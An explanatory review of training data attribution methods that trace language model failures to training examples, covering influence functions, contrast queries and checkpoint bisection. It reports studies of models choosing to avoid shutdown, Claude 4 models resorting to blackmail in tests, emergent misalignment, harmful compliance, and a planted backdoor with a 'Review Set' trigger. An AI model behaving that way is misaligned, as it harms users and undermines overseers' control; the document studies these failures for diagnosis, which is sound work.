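# Tracing Model Failures to Training Data: Influence Analysis and Training Dynamics

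## What it means to trace a failure to training data

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training data by how much it contributed to something the model does. Developers of language models use it largely to explain failures. When a model states a falsehood, helps with a request it should refuse, or develops an odd habit, they want to know which of the millions of texts in its training data are responsible. The central idea comes from statistics, where people have long asked how a fitted line would move if one data point were missing.

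In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on C4, a large collection of English web text, and gave it the prompt "Présent is in the following language:". The model answered "English" instead of the expected "French". The researchers then ran their attribution method, TrackStar, over all 365 million passages in C4. The third-ranked result was a web page that repeated one notice over and over: "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages."

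The page is a plausible cause of the failure, since it repeatedly links the word "English" to talk of languages. But Chang and colleagues discuss it among their noisy results and suspect that a long, repetitive page can score highly without being very relevant. They allow that it may also have strengthened the model's general tendency to answer "English" to any question about language.

Whether the model would still have answered "English" without that page in its training data is a question about influence. The influence of a training example is the change in a measured behaviour that would follow from removing the example from training, or from giving it more or less weight. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the existing model with one that, in nearly every case, nobody has trained.

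### How training leaves its mark on a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model in the "Présent" case has 8 billion of them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad that prediction was. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next, and high when it did not.

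Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases. The program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An example affects the model only through these nudges, and the finished parameters contain no record of which example caused which nudge, so tracing is difficult even for a developer who has kept all the data.

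Checkpoints and activations provide more evidence for tracing a failure. Checkpoints are copies of the parameters that developers save during training so they can see how the model behaved at an earlier point. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next as it processes a text. Unlike parameters, activations change from prompt to prompt, and some tracing methods compare the activations that two texts produce.

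Training also happens in stages, each with different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with desired responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule (the reward) rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more probable.

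Training stages differ greatly in how much data they use. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a phase many developers call midtraining. They used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 pairs for preference training. A failure that entered during preference training therefore has a few hundred thousand possible sources, while one that entered during pretraining may have hundreds of millions.

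### Resembling, containing and changing

People who say that a training example is "behind" an output may mean that the example resembles the output, contains the information in it, or changed it. Only the last is a claim about influence. The three claims are easy to confuse because they are often true at the same time and because resemblance is much easier to check.

The standard tool for checking resemblance is BM25, a text-search score. It ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight than common ones. BM25 does not use the model, so two models with the same training data would get the same list of documents for the same query, even if they behaved quite differently.

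Chang and colleagues measured how much the claims differ. They took 5,415 facts and used several methods to search C4 for the passages behind each one. BM25 compared words. Gecko, a text-embedding model, compared meanings by turning each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. TrackStar compared gradients, on the assumption that training on one text affects the model's predictions on another if both push the parameters in the same direction.

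They then scored every method in two ways. The first score, mean reciprocal rank, measures how high a method ranks passages that state the fact. A method earns 1 if such a passage comes first in its list, 1/2 if the earliest one comes second, and so on, averaged over all facts. For the second score, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

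| Method | What it compares | Finding passages that state the fact | Change in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | Meaning | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | Gradients | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 is about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages it finds affect the model less than half as much. In a companion test on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled in the dataset as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar picked.

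The second score is not quite influence as defined above, because it adds a step at the end of training and removes nothing. It probably also favours TrackStar, since comparing gradients is close to predicting the effect of one more gradient step. And a passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little left to teach it at the end. But the reversal is large, and the passages help explain it. For the correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which does not mention Munich. Passages like this seem to feed general expectations about which sort of answer follows which sort of question, and the model relies on those when it lacks the specific fact. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, and the passages with high influence scores more often stated the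 fact.

Wrong answers follow a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 of their model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, it retrieved a passage that supports the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct but missing from the answer key. For example, the key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. Far more of the retrieved passages matched the question only in part, by a name or a place. So a developer debugging a false statement will often find that no false document lies behind it.

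### Asking the question by experiment

The most direct way to measure the influence of training data is to remove it and retrain the model. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. They suspected that models behave badly in the role of an AI assistant partly because the web is full of stories and warnings about AI systems that behave badly. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as discussion of AI, and the researchers replaced it with extra copies of other documents to keep the total amount of data the same. They then tested the filtered model and a model trained on the original data with questions that offer an AI assistant an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as a way to avoid shutdown. The model trained on the original data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the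 rates were 40% and 22%.

That is good evidence that text about AI influences this behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about particular documents, because the blocklist removed nearly all discussion of AI, friendly or hostile. Testing individual passages by retraining is impractical. Each of these training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and testing the passages of C4 one at a time would take 365 million runs. Nearly all the methods in this field therefore try to estimate the effect of removing data without retraining the model.

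Removing examples one at a time would also give misleading answers in some cases. Suppose a thousand pages repeat the same false claim. Deleting any one of them doesn't change the model's answer, so each page has an influence close to zero, but deleting all thousand might correct the error. A statement about influence therefore has to specify what is removed. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work scores single examples, while some scores tokens, groups of examples or entire sources. It also notes that methods for groups often assume the members' effects add up, an assumption that fails for the thousand pages in the example above.

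Fixing a failure also reveals less about its cause than it may seem to. Tice and colleagues got their biggest improvement by adding data. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, a far larger drop than removal achieved. The same caution applies to *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked why Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had spread from some unrelated part of training, or whether safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation, and write that the model "most likely" got its expectations of AI behaviour from science fiction. They tested this by adding stories about well-behaved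 AIs, which did lower the rate of misaligned behaviour. That result fits their explanation, but it would also fit if science fiction had little to do with the blackmail and good examples help regardless.

### The failures that researchers try to trace

Factual errors like the "Présent" answer, including invented statements, are the most studied kind of failure. One invention with an unusually clear history is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that began turning up in scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports a guess by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, that the phrase arose from faulty digital processing of a 1959 article printed in two columns. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it into AI systems and call it a "digital fossil". According to Freethink's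 *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, it probably reached the model GPT-3 through Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and Claude 3.5 has produced it too. Strictly, this is evidence only that the training data contain the phrase, but it is stronger evidence than usual of where the output came from, because a model is unlikely to arrive at such a strange phrase by another route.

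Harmful compliance means helping with a request that the model should refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates why OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distracting addition. The search for the cause covered 378,341 preference pairs. Few other models were suitable, because a retraining test needs the original data and the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish.

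Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with other datasets and after reinforcement learning. This is an extreme case of training data influencing outputs it does not resemble. The harmful answers share no subject and hardly any words with the code, so a search for text similar to the answers is unlikely to find it. The code alone does not explain the effect either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational caused it.

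Unwanted habits of style do less damage but can be just as hard to explain. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but tended to favour metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI also found many examples containing creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. Because the reward is part of the cause, removing these examples may not be enough to stop the habit.

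### Origins in statistics

The idea of judging a data point by the effect of removing it is older than neural networks. In 1974 Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which gives the shift in an estimate when an observation at a particular value gets a tiny amount of extra weight. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook introduced what is now called Cook's distance, which measures, as a single number, how much all of a regression's fitted values change when one observation is deleted and the model is refitted. In ordinary linear regression, an exact formula gives this number from the original fit, without refitting. Neural networks have no such formula. In 2017 Koh and Liang applied influence functions to them, using gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removal without retraining. Deng and colleagues note that the derivation relies on assumptions that large networks violate,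 and that the original experiments used small networks.

### The order of work

The "Présent" answer can illustrate how to trace any of the failures above. A researcher first expresses the failure as a number, such as the gap between the probabilities of "English" and "French" after that prompt. The researcher then uses checkpoints to find the training stage, and roughly the step, at which the number went wrong, which can rule out many training examples. An attribution method ranks the remaining examples. The ranking is an estimate, and a repetitive web page in third place may be a cause or just noise, so the researcher then checks the ranking, ideally by retraining without the top-ranked examples and measuring the gap again. If the gap closes, the developer has good grounds for changing the data.

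## Stating the failure as a quantity that can be traced

An attribution method can only rank training examples by their effect on a number, so a complaint that a model gets capital cities wrong or gives in to harmful requests must first be expressed as one. This number is called the query, written f. *MAGIC* (2025) defines it as a measurement function, which takes a trained model and returns a single value. For the "Présent" failure, f could be the gap between the model's scores for "English" and "French", or the log-probability of "English", which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. The choice of f can change which training examples rank highest.

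### Where the query enters the calculation

Suppose a model takes one more training step on an example z. The step changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the step is small enough, f changes by about

−η ∇f · ∇ℓ(z)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. An example gets a high score if the step that lowers its loss also raises f. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that more elaborate methods keep this form. These methods put an extra factor between the two gradients to describe how the model would respond to a change in its data.

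Every score contains the gradient of f, so f must have a useful gradient. The most natural measures of failure don't have one. For example, whether the model got a question right is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the parameters almost never flips it. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies grammar, uses the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and a matched ungrammatical one.

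The choice of stand-in can matter even when effects are computed exactly. Li and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could compute the exact effect of one extra training step. They ranked the same training examples by their effect on three quantities: the loss on a test picture, the raw score for its correct label, and the lead of that score over the highest score for any other label. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the ranking by loss agreed with the ranking by lead at 0.75 and with the ranking by raw score at only 0.41. Some choices make no difference to the exact ranking, such as using the probability of an answer to a single prompt or the logarithm of that probability, because one always rises with the other.

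### The whole output or the words that are wrong

The usual default is the loss on the bad output, which is its negative log-probability. To use it, the developer doesn't have to decide which part of the output is wrong or what the model should have written. But most of a bad output is usually fine. A false biography still has correct grammar and a plausible structure, and the examples that taught the model those things also make the false biography more probable. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential examples for small models shared many tokens with the output, while those for larger models had more abstract similarities to it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that the most influential samples for one completion shared many of its tokens.

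A developer who knows which words are wrong can compute f from those words alone. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", f is the log-probability of "Sydney" given the five words before it. Picking out the wrong words is easy for an incorrect date or name but hard for a condescending tone.

Training documents have a similar problem, since only a few of their words may contain the evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. Their query was already a single answer token, but standard methods still averaged over every token in each training document, which obscured the few that mattered.

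The standard training loss makes this worse. For a token with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. A fact that the model has learned well therefore adds almost nothing to the score of the document it was learned from. In one test, each fact had 50 documents, and the data also contained decoys that copied the query's format. A plain gradient comparison recovered 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds gradients raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

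Invented facts with one-token answers are an easy case, but using log-odds gradients also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. With log-odds gradients, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients. For EK-FAC, an influence-function method, it grew from 30% to 46% with a version of the log-odds gradients that keeps only the top tokens, though choosing the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark.

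### What a contrast cancels

A contrast query subtracts the log-probability of a matched good output from that of the bad one:

f = log p(bad) − log p(good)

The table lists five possible training texts for the model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. For each text, it shows how much one training step on that text would change the log-probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra". The figures are invented for illustration.

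| Training text | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Peru is Lima. | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Sydney, the capital of Australia, has a famous opera house. | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Perth and Darwin are cities in Australia. | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Sydney is Australia's largest city. | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.50 |

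A plain query on "Sydney" ranks the sentence about Peru first, because it has the same format as the prompt and so teaches the model to put a city name there. The sentence about Perth and Darwin scores well because it is about the same country. Even the correct statement gets a positive score. Contrasting "Sydney" with "Canberra" cancels the effect of the first two sentences, which make both names more probable by about the same amount. The correct statement drops to the bottom, and the false claim moves to the top. The second-ranked sentence is true, but it ties Sydney closely to Australia and could well contribute to the error too.

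Format strongly affects loss gradients in real models. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They then measured how closely the loss gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Different benchmarks in the same format scored about 0.4, while the same benchmark in two different kinds of format scored about 0.

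When the contrast is between two single tokens, f is just the difference between their logits, the raw scores that a language model computes for every possible next token. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits. That term is the same for "Sydney" and "Canberra", so it cancels in the subtraction.

The good output must differ from the bad one only in the fault. Suppose a model invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. Comparing the invented birthplace with the true one cancels out the influence of the examples that taught the model to answer such questions, and those examples may be the real cause. Using "I don't know" as the good output preserves their influence, but the two outputs then also differ in form.

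### Contrastive error attribution

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, made an early case for contrasts, mainly using models that summarise news. They argue that making the wrong output less likely isn't enough. Lowering the probability of the wrong label in a two-label classifier necessarily raises the probability of the right one, but a summariser could write countless other things, so removing support for a wrong summary need not make the right one more likely.

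One method starts with a few bad outputs and corrected versions of them. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for a few gradient steps towards the corrections and the other for a few steps towards the errors. It then computes the loss of every training example under both copies. An example with a higher loss under the corrected copy probably supports the error. For small steps, this is close to a gradient comparison with a contrast query, but it is faster because it needs no separate gradient for each training example. Finally, the method trains a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest and uses that classifier to rank the data.

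To test the method on errors with a known cause, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a set of news articles with summaries. In some articles about England, for example, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary only. They made four such swaps, each affecting between 0.35% and 1.17% of the data, and traced each one from five of the resulting errors. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 when every planted example ranks above all the others. Their method averaged 93, compared with 13 for BM25 and 3 for TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons across checkpoints.

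For the swap of London and Belfast, their full method scored 96, compared with 86 without the classifier and 18 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87, so much of the gradient method's apparent weakness came from the query. The test favours contrasts, though, because the planted error changed one name and the correction changed exactly that name back.

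The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries had a hallucination rate of 18.1%, counting people who did not appear in the article as hallucinations. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 such summaries by hand, used them to choose 50,000 training examples to remove, and retrained the model. The rate fell to 5.2%, compared with 14.8% using BM25 to choose the examples and 17.9% using TracIn. The summaries matched the reference texts slightly less well afterwards. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, using five corrected errors cut the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the contrast contributed. The method also assumes that bad data caused the errors, and Ladhak and colleagues concede that it may not help when a model has learned a misleading pattern that does not generalise.

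*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) later uses contrasts to test whether influence functions can find the training sentences from which a model learned a fact or a rule of grammar.

### Many prompts, or a trait

If a failure appears across many prompts, f can be an average over them, which reduces the effect of any one prompt's quirks. The set of prompts need not be large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment using answers to 22, 36 or all 44 test questions, with each set giving its own ranking of the training examples. For each ranking, the researchers split the examples into tenths by rank and trained a separate model on each tenth. The misalignment of these models followed the ranking in much the same way for all three sets of questions.

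The kind of prompt can matter more than the number of prompts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), two sets of harmful prompts gave similar rankings of training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Rankings from a set that also included harmless prompts had a lower correlation with the harmful-only rankings, between 0.63 and 0.72. The mixed set was arguably the better query because it separated examples of refusing harmful requests from examples of complying with harmless ones much more sharply.

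Other failures have no fixed wording. A malicious answer can be about anything, and its log-probability depends heavily on topic and phrasing. For these failures, f can instead be a score for the trait, computed from the model's activations, as in *Concept Influence* (2026).

### The best query depends on the fault

Li and colleagues tested how much the query matters by planting two kinds of fault in the same training set. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 questions, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one and kept the explanation. In another 500, they kept the right answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question. For example, a question asking which word is the odd one out came with the explanation that water is wet.

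They then tried to find each group with four gradient methods and four queries: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation, the logit of the answer, and the answer's margin over the highest-scoring alternative. They measured average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds. A random ranking gets about 0.10.

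The best query differed between the two groups. For wrong answers, the answer logit and margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the explanation loss scored between 0.11 and 0.13, hardly better than chance. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss did better, scoring 0.60 with the simplest gradient comparison, against 0.24 for the answer margin. The loss on the whole response was better at finding bad explanations than wrong answers, probably because the answer is a small part of the response. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

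Their second experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The model learned to answer incorrectly when the prompt began with "Review Set" and contained a note about a "calibration protocol". The training data had 500 poisoned examples, 500 harmless examples that paired the same note with the heading "Practice Set" and the correct answer, and 4,000 clean examples. After training, the attack worked 80.9% of the time. Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model, with the following results for TracIn.

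| Query | Average precision for poisoned examples | Attack success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response loss | 0.481 | 56.3% |
| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 79.5% |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 5.3% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 5.1% |
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 80.9% |

Removing all 500 poisoned examples would have brought the attack down to 5.0%, so the two answer queries worked almost as well as knowing exactly which examples were poisoned. The explanation loss gave little signal for finding the poisoned examples, because their explanations had been left correct. The whole-response figures varied widely between the three runs.

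The margin is a form of contrast, but it did no better here than the answer logit alone. This fits Ladhak and colleagues' argument that a contrast adds less in classifiers, because when there are only a few possible answers, pushing one up tends to push the others down.

A good query is also not enough if the method doesn't suit the task. With the other three gradient methods, no query scored above 0.23 on Qwen's backdoor. On Llama, which learned a weaker backdoor, TracIn with the answer logit reached only 0.46, while simply comparing activations reached 0.63. In a separate test on mislabelled pictures, replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered the score of LiSSA, an influence-function method, from 0.54 to 0.42.

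The choice of prompt and target answer matters as much as the choice between loss and logit. When Li and colleagues removed the note from the prompt but kept the wrong answer as the target, TracIn's score with the answer logit fell from 0.87 to 0.31. When they kept the note and made the correct answer the target, it fell to 0.06. A score below chance suggests that the poisoned examples were mostly ranked at the bottom of the list, as expected for examples that make the correct answer less likely.

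### Signs of a badly chosen query

One warning sign is that the top examples share the query's format and little else. Kim and colleagues found this in the published output of LESS, a method that selects training data by comparing gradients. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in LESS's selection as in the available data. The decoys in the experiment by Yu and colleagues had a similar effect, and TRAK found almost none of the right documents when the decoys were present. Shared format doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, since training on the right format can improve a model's answers. But if the failure is a false belief about Australia, a list of unrelated quiz questions probably explains only why the model answered with a city.

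Another sign is a ranking that changes when the developer rewords the prompt. A query that captures the error about Australia's capital should rank similar training examples highly for "Australia's capital city is" and "The seat of Australia's government is the city of". If the two lists have little in common, f depends mostly on the wording, and averaging over several phrasings is safer. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses a related test, which checks whether the gradient of a paraphrased training example is closer to the original's than to any other example's.

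Both checks should cover more than the first result. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which traces how models state their confidence, the top example from one model's later training was unrelated to the question and had a very low score. Running the query on a similar prompt that the model answers correctly also helps. If the same examples rank highest, they are unlikely to explain the failure.

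## Finding the training stage and step at which a failure appears

Once a developer has a number f that measures a failure, they can compute f on earlier copies of the model to find when the failure appeared. Developers usually rule out causes outside the training data first, then compare the model after each training stage, and then search the checkpoints within the stage where f changed. This requires only evaluating saved models.

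### Faults in the software

Some failures come from the systems that run a model rather than from what the model learned. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in these systems. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third was a compiler error that sometimes dropped the most probable next token from consideration.

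Thai characters in an English answer can look like a sign of messy training data even when the cause is a bug in the software that runs the model. Such a bug leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the failure varies with things that training data can't affect, such as the server or the number of requests that the hardware processes together. With the compiler error, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Varied answers are weak evidence of such a bug, because models normally choose tokens with some randomness. A better test is to load the same parameters into a separate, trusted implementation and compare the token probabilities for the same prompt. If the failure disappears, there is no training example to trace.

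Faults in the training software are harder to recognise because they do change the parameters. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without an error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training.

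Some of these faults closely resemble a data problem. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the software left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so training never taught the model to stop. A developer who saw the model ramble might search the data for rambling replies and find nothing wrong. In another case, the software loaded gpt-oss-20b with some weight matrices transposed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell.

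| Source of the failure | Typical signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | The failure varies with the server, the date or the load | Run the same parameters on a trusted implementation |
| Training software | The failure begins after a restart or a software change, or appears whatever the data | Compare the processed tokens and a single training step with a trusted reference |
| Training data | The failure stays with the parameters and changes when the data change | Retrain on altered data |

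Comparisons with a trusted reference first found 29 of the 32 silent problems. The counts come from frameworks that had only recently added support for new models, so they probably overstate the risk in an established setup. The counts still justify checking the exact tokens that entered the loss before blaming the source documents.

### Comparing stages on the same prompts

The next step is to run the same prompts through the checkpoint from the end of each training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this with OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, to trace a bias towards harmless options on the user's side of a conversation. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training. The Think model, which is designed for long reasoning,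 went through the same stages but never developed the bias.

The Instruct model's preference pairs ranked chat responses, while the Think model's pairs contrasted output from a strong reasoning model with output from a weak one. The suspected cause is therefore the Instruct preference data rather than preference training in general. Few developers get such a convenient comparison, because consecutive stages usually differ in data, training objective and settings all at once.

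Comparing only the first and last models can miss a failure that appears partway through training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the smaller OLMo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark, and the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised it, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed the rise, leaving the final Instruct model at 3.9%. The size of such a rise depends heavily on the prompts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* measured a rise from 39.3% to 70.0% during preference training in the same model family, using harmful role-play requests selected because they exposed the problem.

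The prompts also have to work at every stage. A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) put three worked examples before each question for base models. Because examples also teach a format, it used one version with lists and emphasis and another without them. Tracing a failure also requires knowing the order in which the checkpoints were trained. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the OLMo 3 Instruct models were trained first on the Think models' fine-tuning data and then on their own, so a failure in an Instruct model could come from the Think data.

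A training stage can also reveal something the model learned in an earlier stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, and the model after supervised fine-tuning failed 58 times. Yet a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, could recover the information from the base model with 78.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning may have mainly taught the model to use what it already represented. Similarly, a harmful behavior that first appears after fine-tuning may come from pretraining.

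### Bisecting the checkpoints

Suppose the failure appears during a stage with 64 checkpoints. It is absent when the stage begins and present at checkpoint 64. Bisection tests the middle checkpoint of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the onset. If the failure first appears at checkpoint 41, the search runs as follows.

| Test | Checkpoint | Failure present? | Remaining range for the onset |
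|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | No | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | No | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Yes | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Yes | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Yes | 41 |

Six tests are enough for 64 checkpoints because 2⁶ = 64, and ten would be enough for 1,024. If each test takes 500 responses, the search uses 3,000, while testing every checkpoint before the last would use 31,500. The suspect batches between checkpoints 40 and 41 can still contain a lot of text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters whose pretraining used about 9.8 million tokens per step, so a gap of 1,000 steps would contain almost 10 billion tokens.

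If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so a developer should retest the checkpoints on either side of the result with more prompts.

A bigger problem is that bisection assumes the failure stays once it has appeared. If the failure also occurs at checkpoints 10 to 15, disappears, and returns permanently at 41, it is absent at checkpoint 32, so the search skips the first half. If the earlier episode lasts from 20 to 35 instead, the failure is present at 32 and the search ends at 20. Testing every eighth checkpoint first and then bisecting one of the gaps takes ten tests. This detects the episode from 20 to 35 but still misses the one from 10 to 15, which falls between the tests at 8 and 16.

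Temporary failures do occur in real models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". It used Pythia, a family of models EleutherAI released for research on training. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher in only 31.7% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, but it later became almost perfect. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so the loss curve did not reveal the problem.

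Researchers with scores for every checkpoint can instead use change-point detection, which looks for the step that best divides a curve into a before and an after. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two detectors to a model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences during 30,800 training steps. One chose the step with the largest difference between the average values before and after it. The other also accounted for changes in the spread of the values. For nine kinds of sentence that the model learned late, the average change point was step 20,367 with the simpler detector and step 6,994 with the other. When two reasonable methods disagree by that much, the curve may have no single step that marks the onset.

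### Gradual changes that look sudden

The "Présent" failure shows how a precise onset can mislead. Suppose f, the log-probability of "English" minus that of "French", starts at −3.25 and rises by 0.1 per checkpoint, reaching −0.05 at checkpoint 32 and +0.05 at checkpoint 33. A developer who looks only at the model's top answer sees "French" up to checkpoint 32 and "English" from checkpoint 33 on, so bisection returns 33. But the batches just before checkpoint 33 raised f by the same 0.1 as the batches between any other two consecutive checkpoints.

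Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a version of this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of a probability that rises smoothly. Multi-token answers exaggerate the effect. If a model gets each of ten tokens right with probability 0.8, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, compared with 60% at 0.95.

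Some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. So it makes sense to plot f alongside the failure rate. If both jump, the batches near the jump are more suspect than if only the failure rate jumps.

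*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) shows that sharp changes on subsets of the data can be hidden in a smooth overall loss curve when they happen at different times. A failure rate averaged over many kinds of prompt can look gradual for the same reason, and splitting the prompts by topic or format may show when the failure began in each group.

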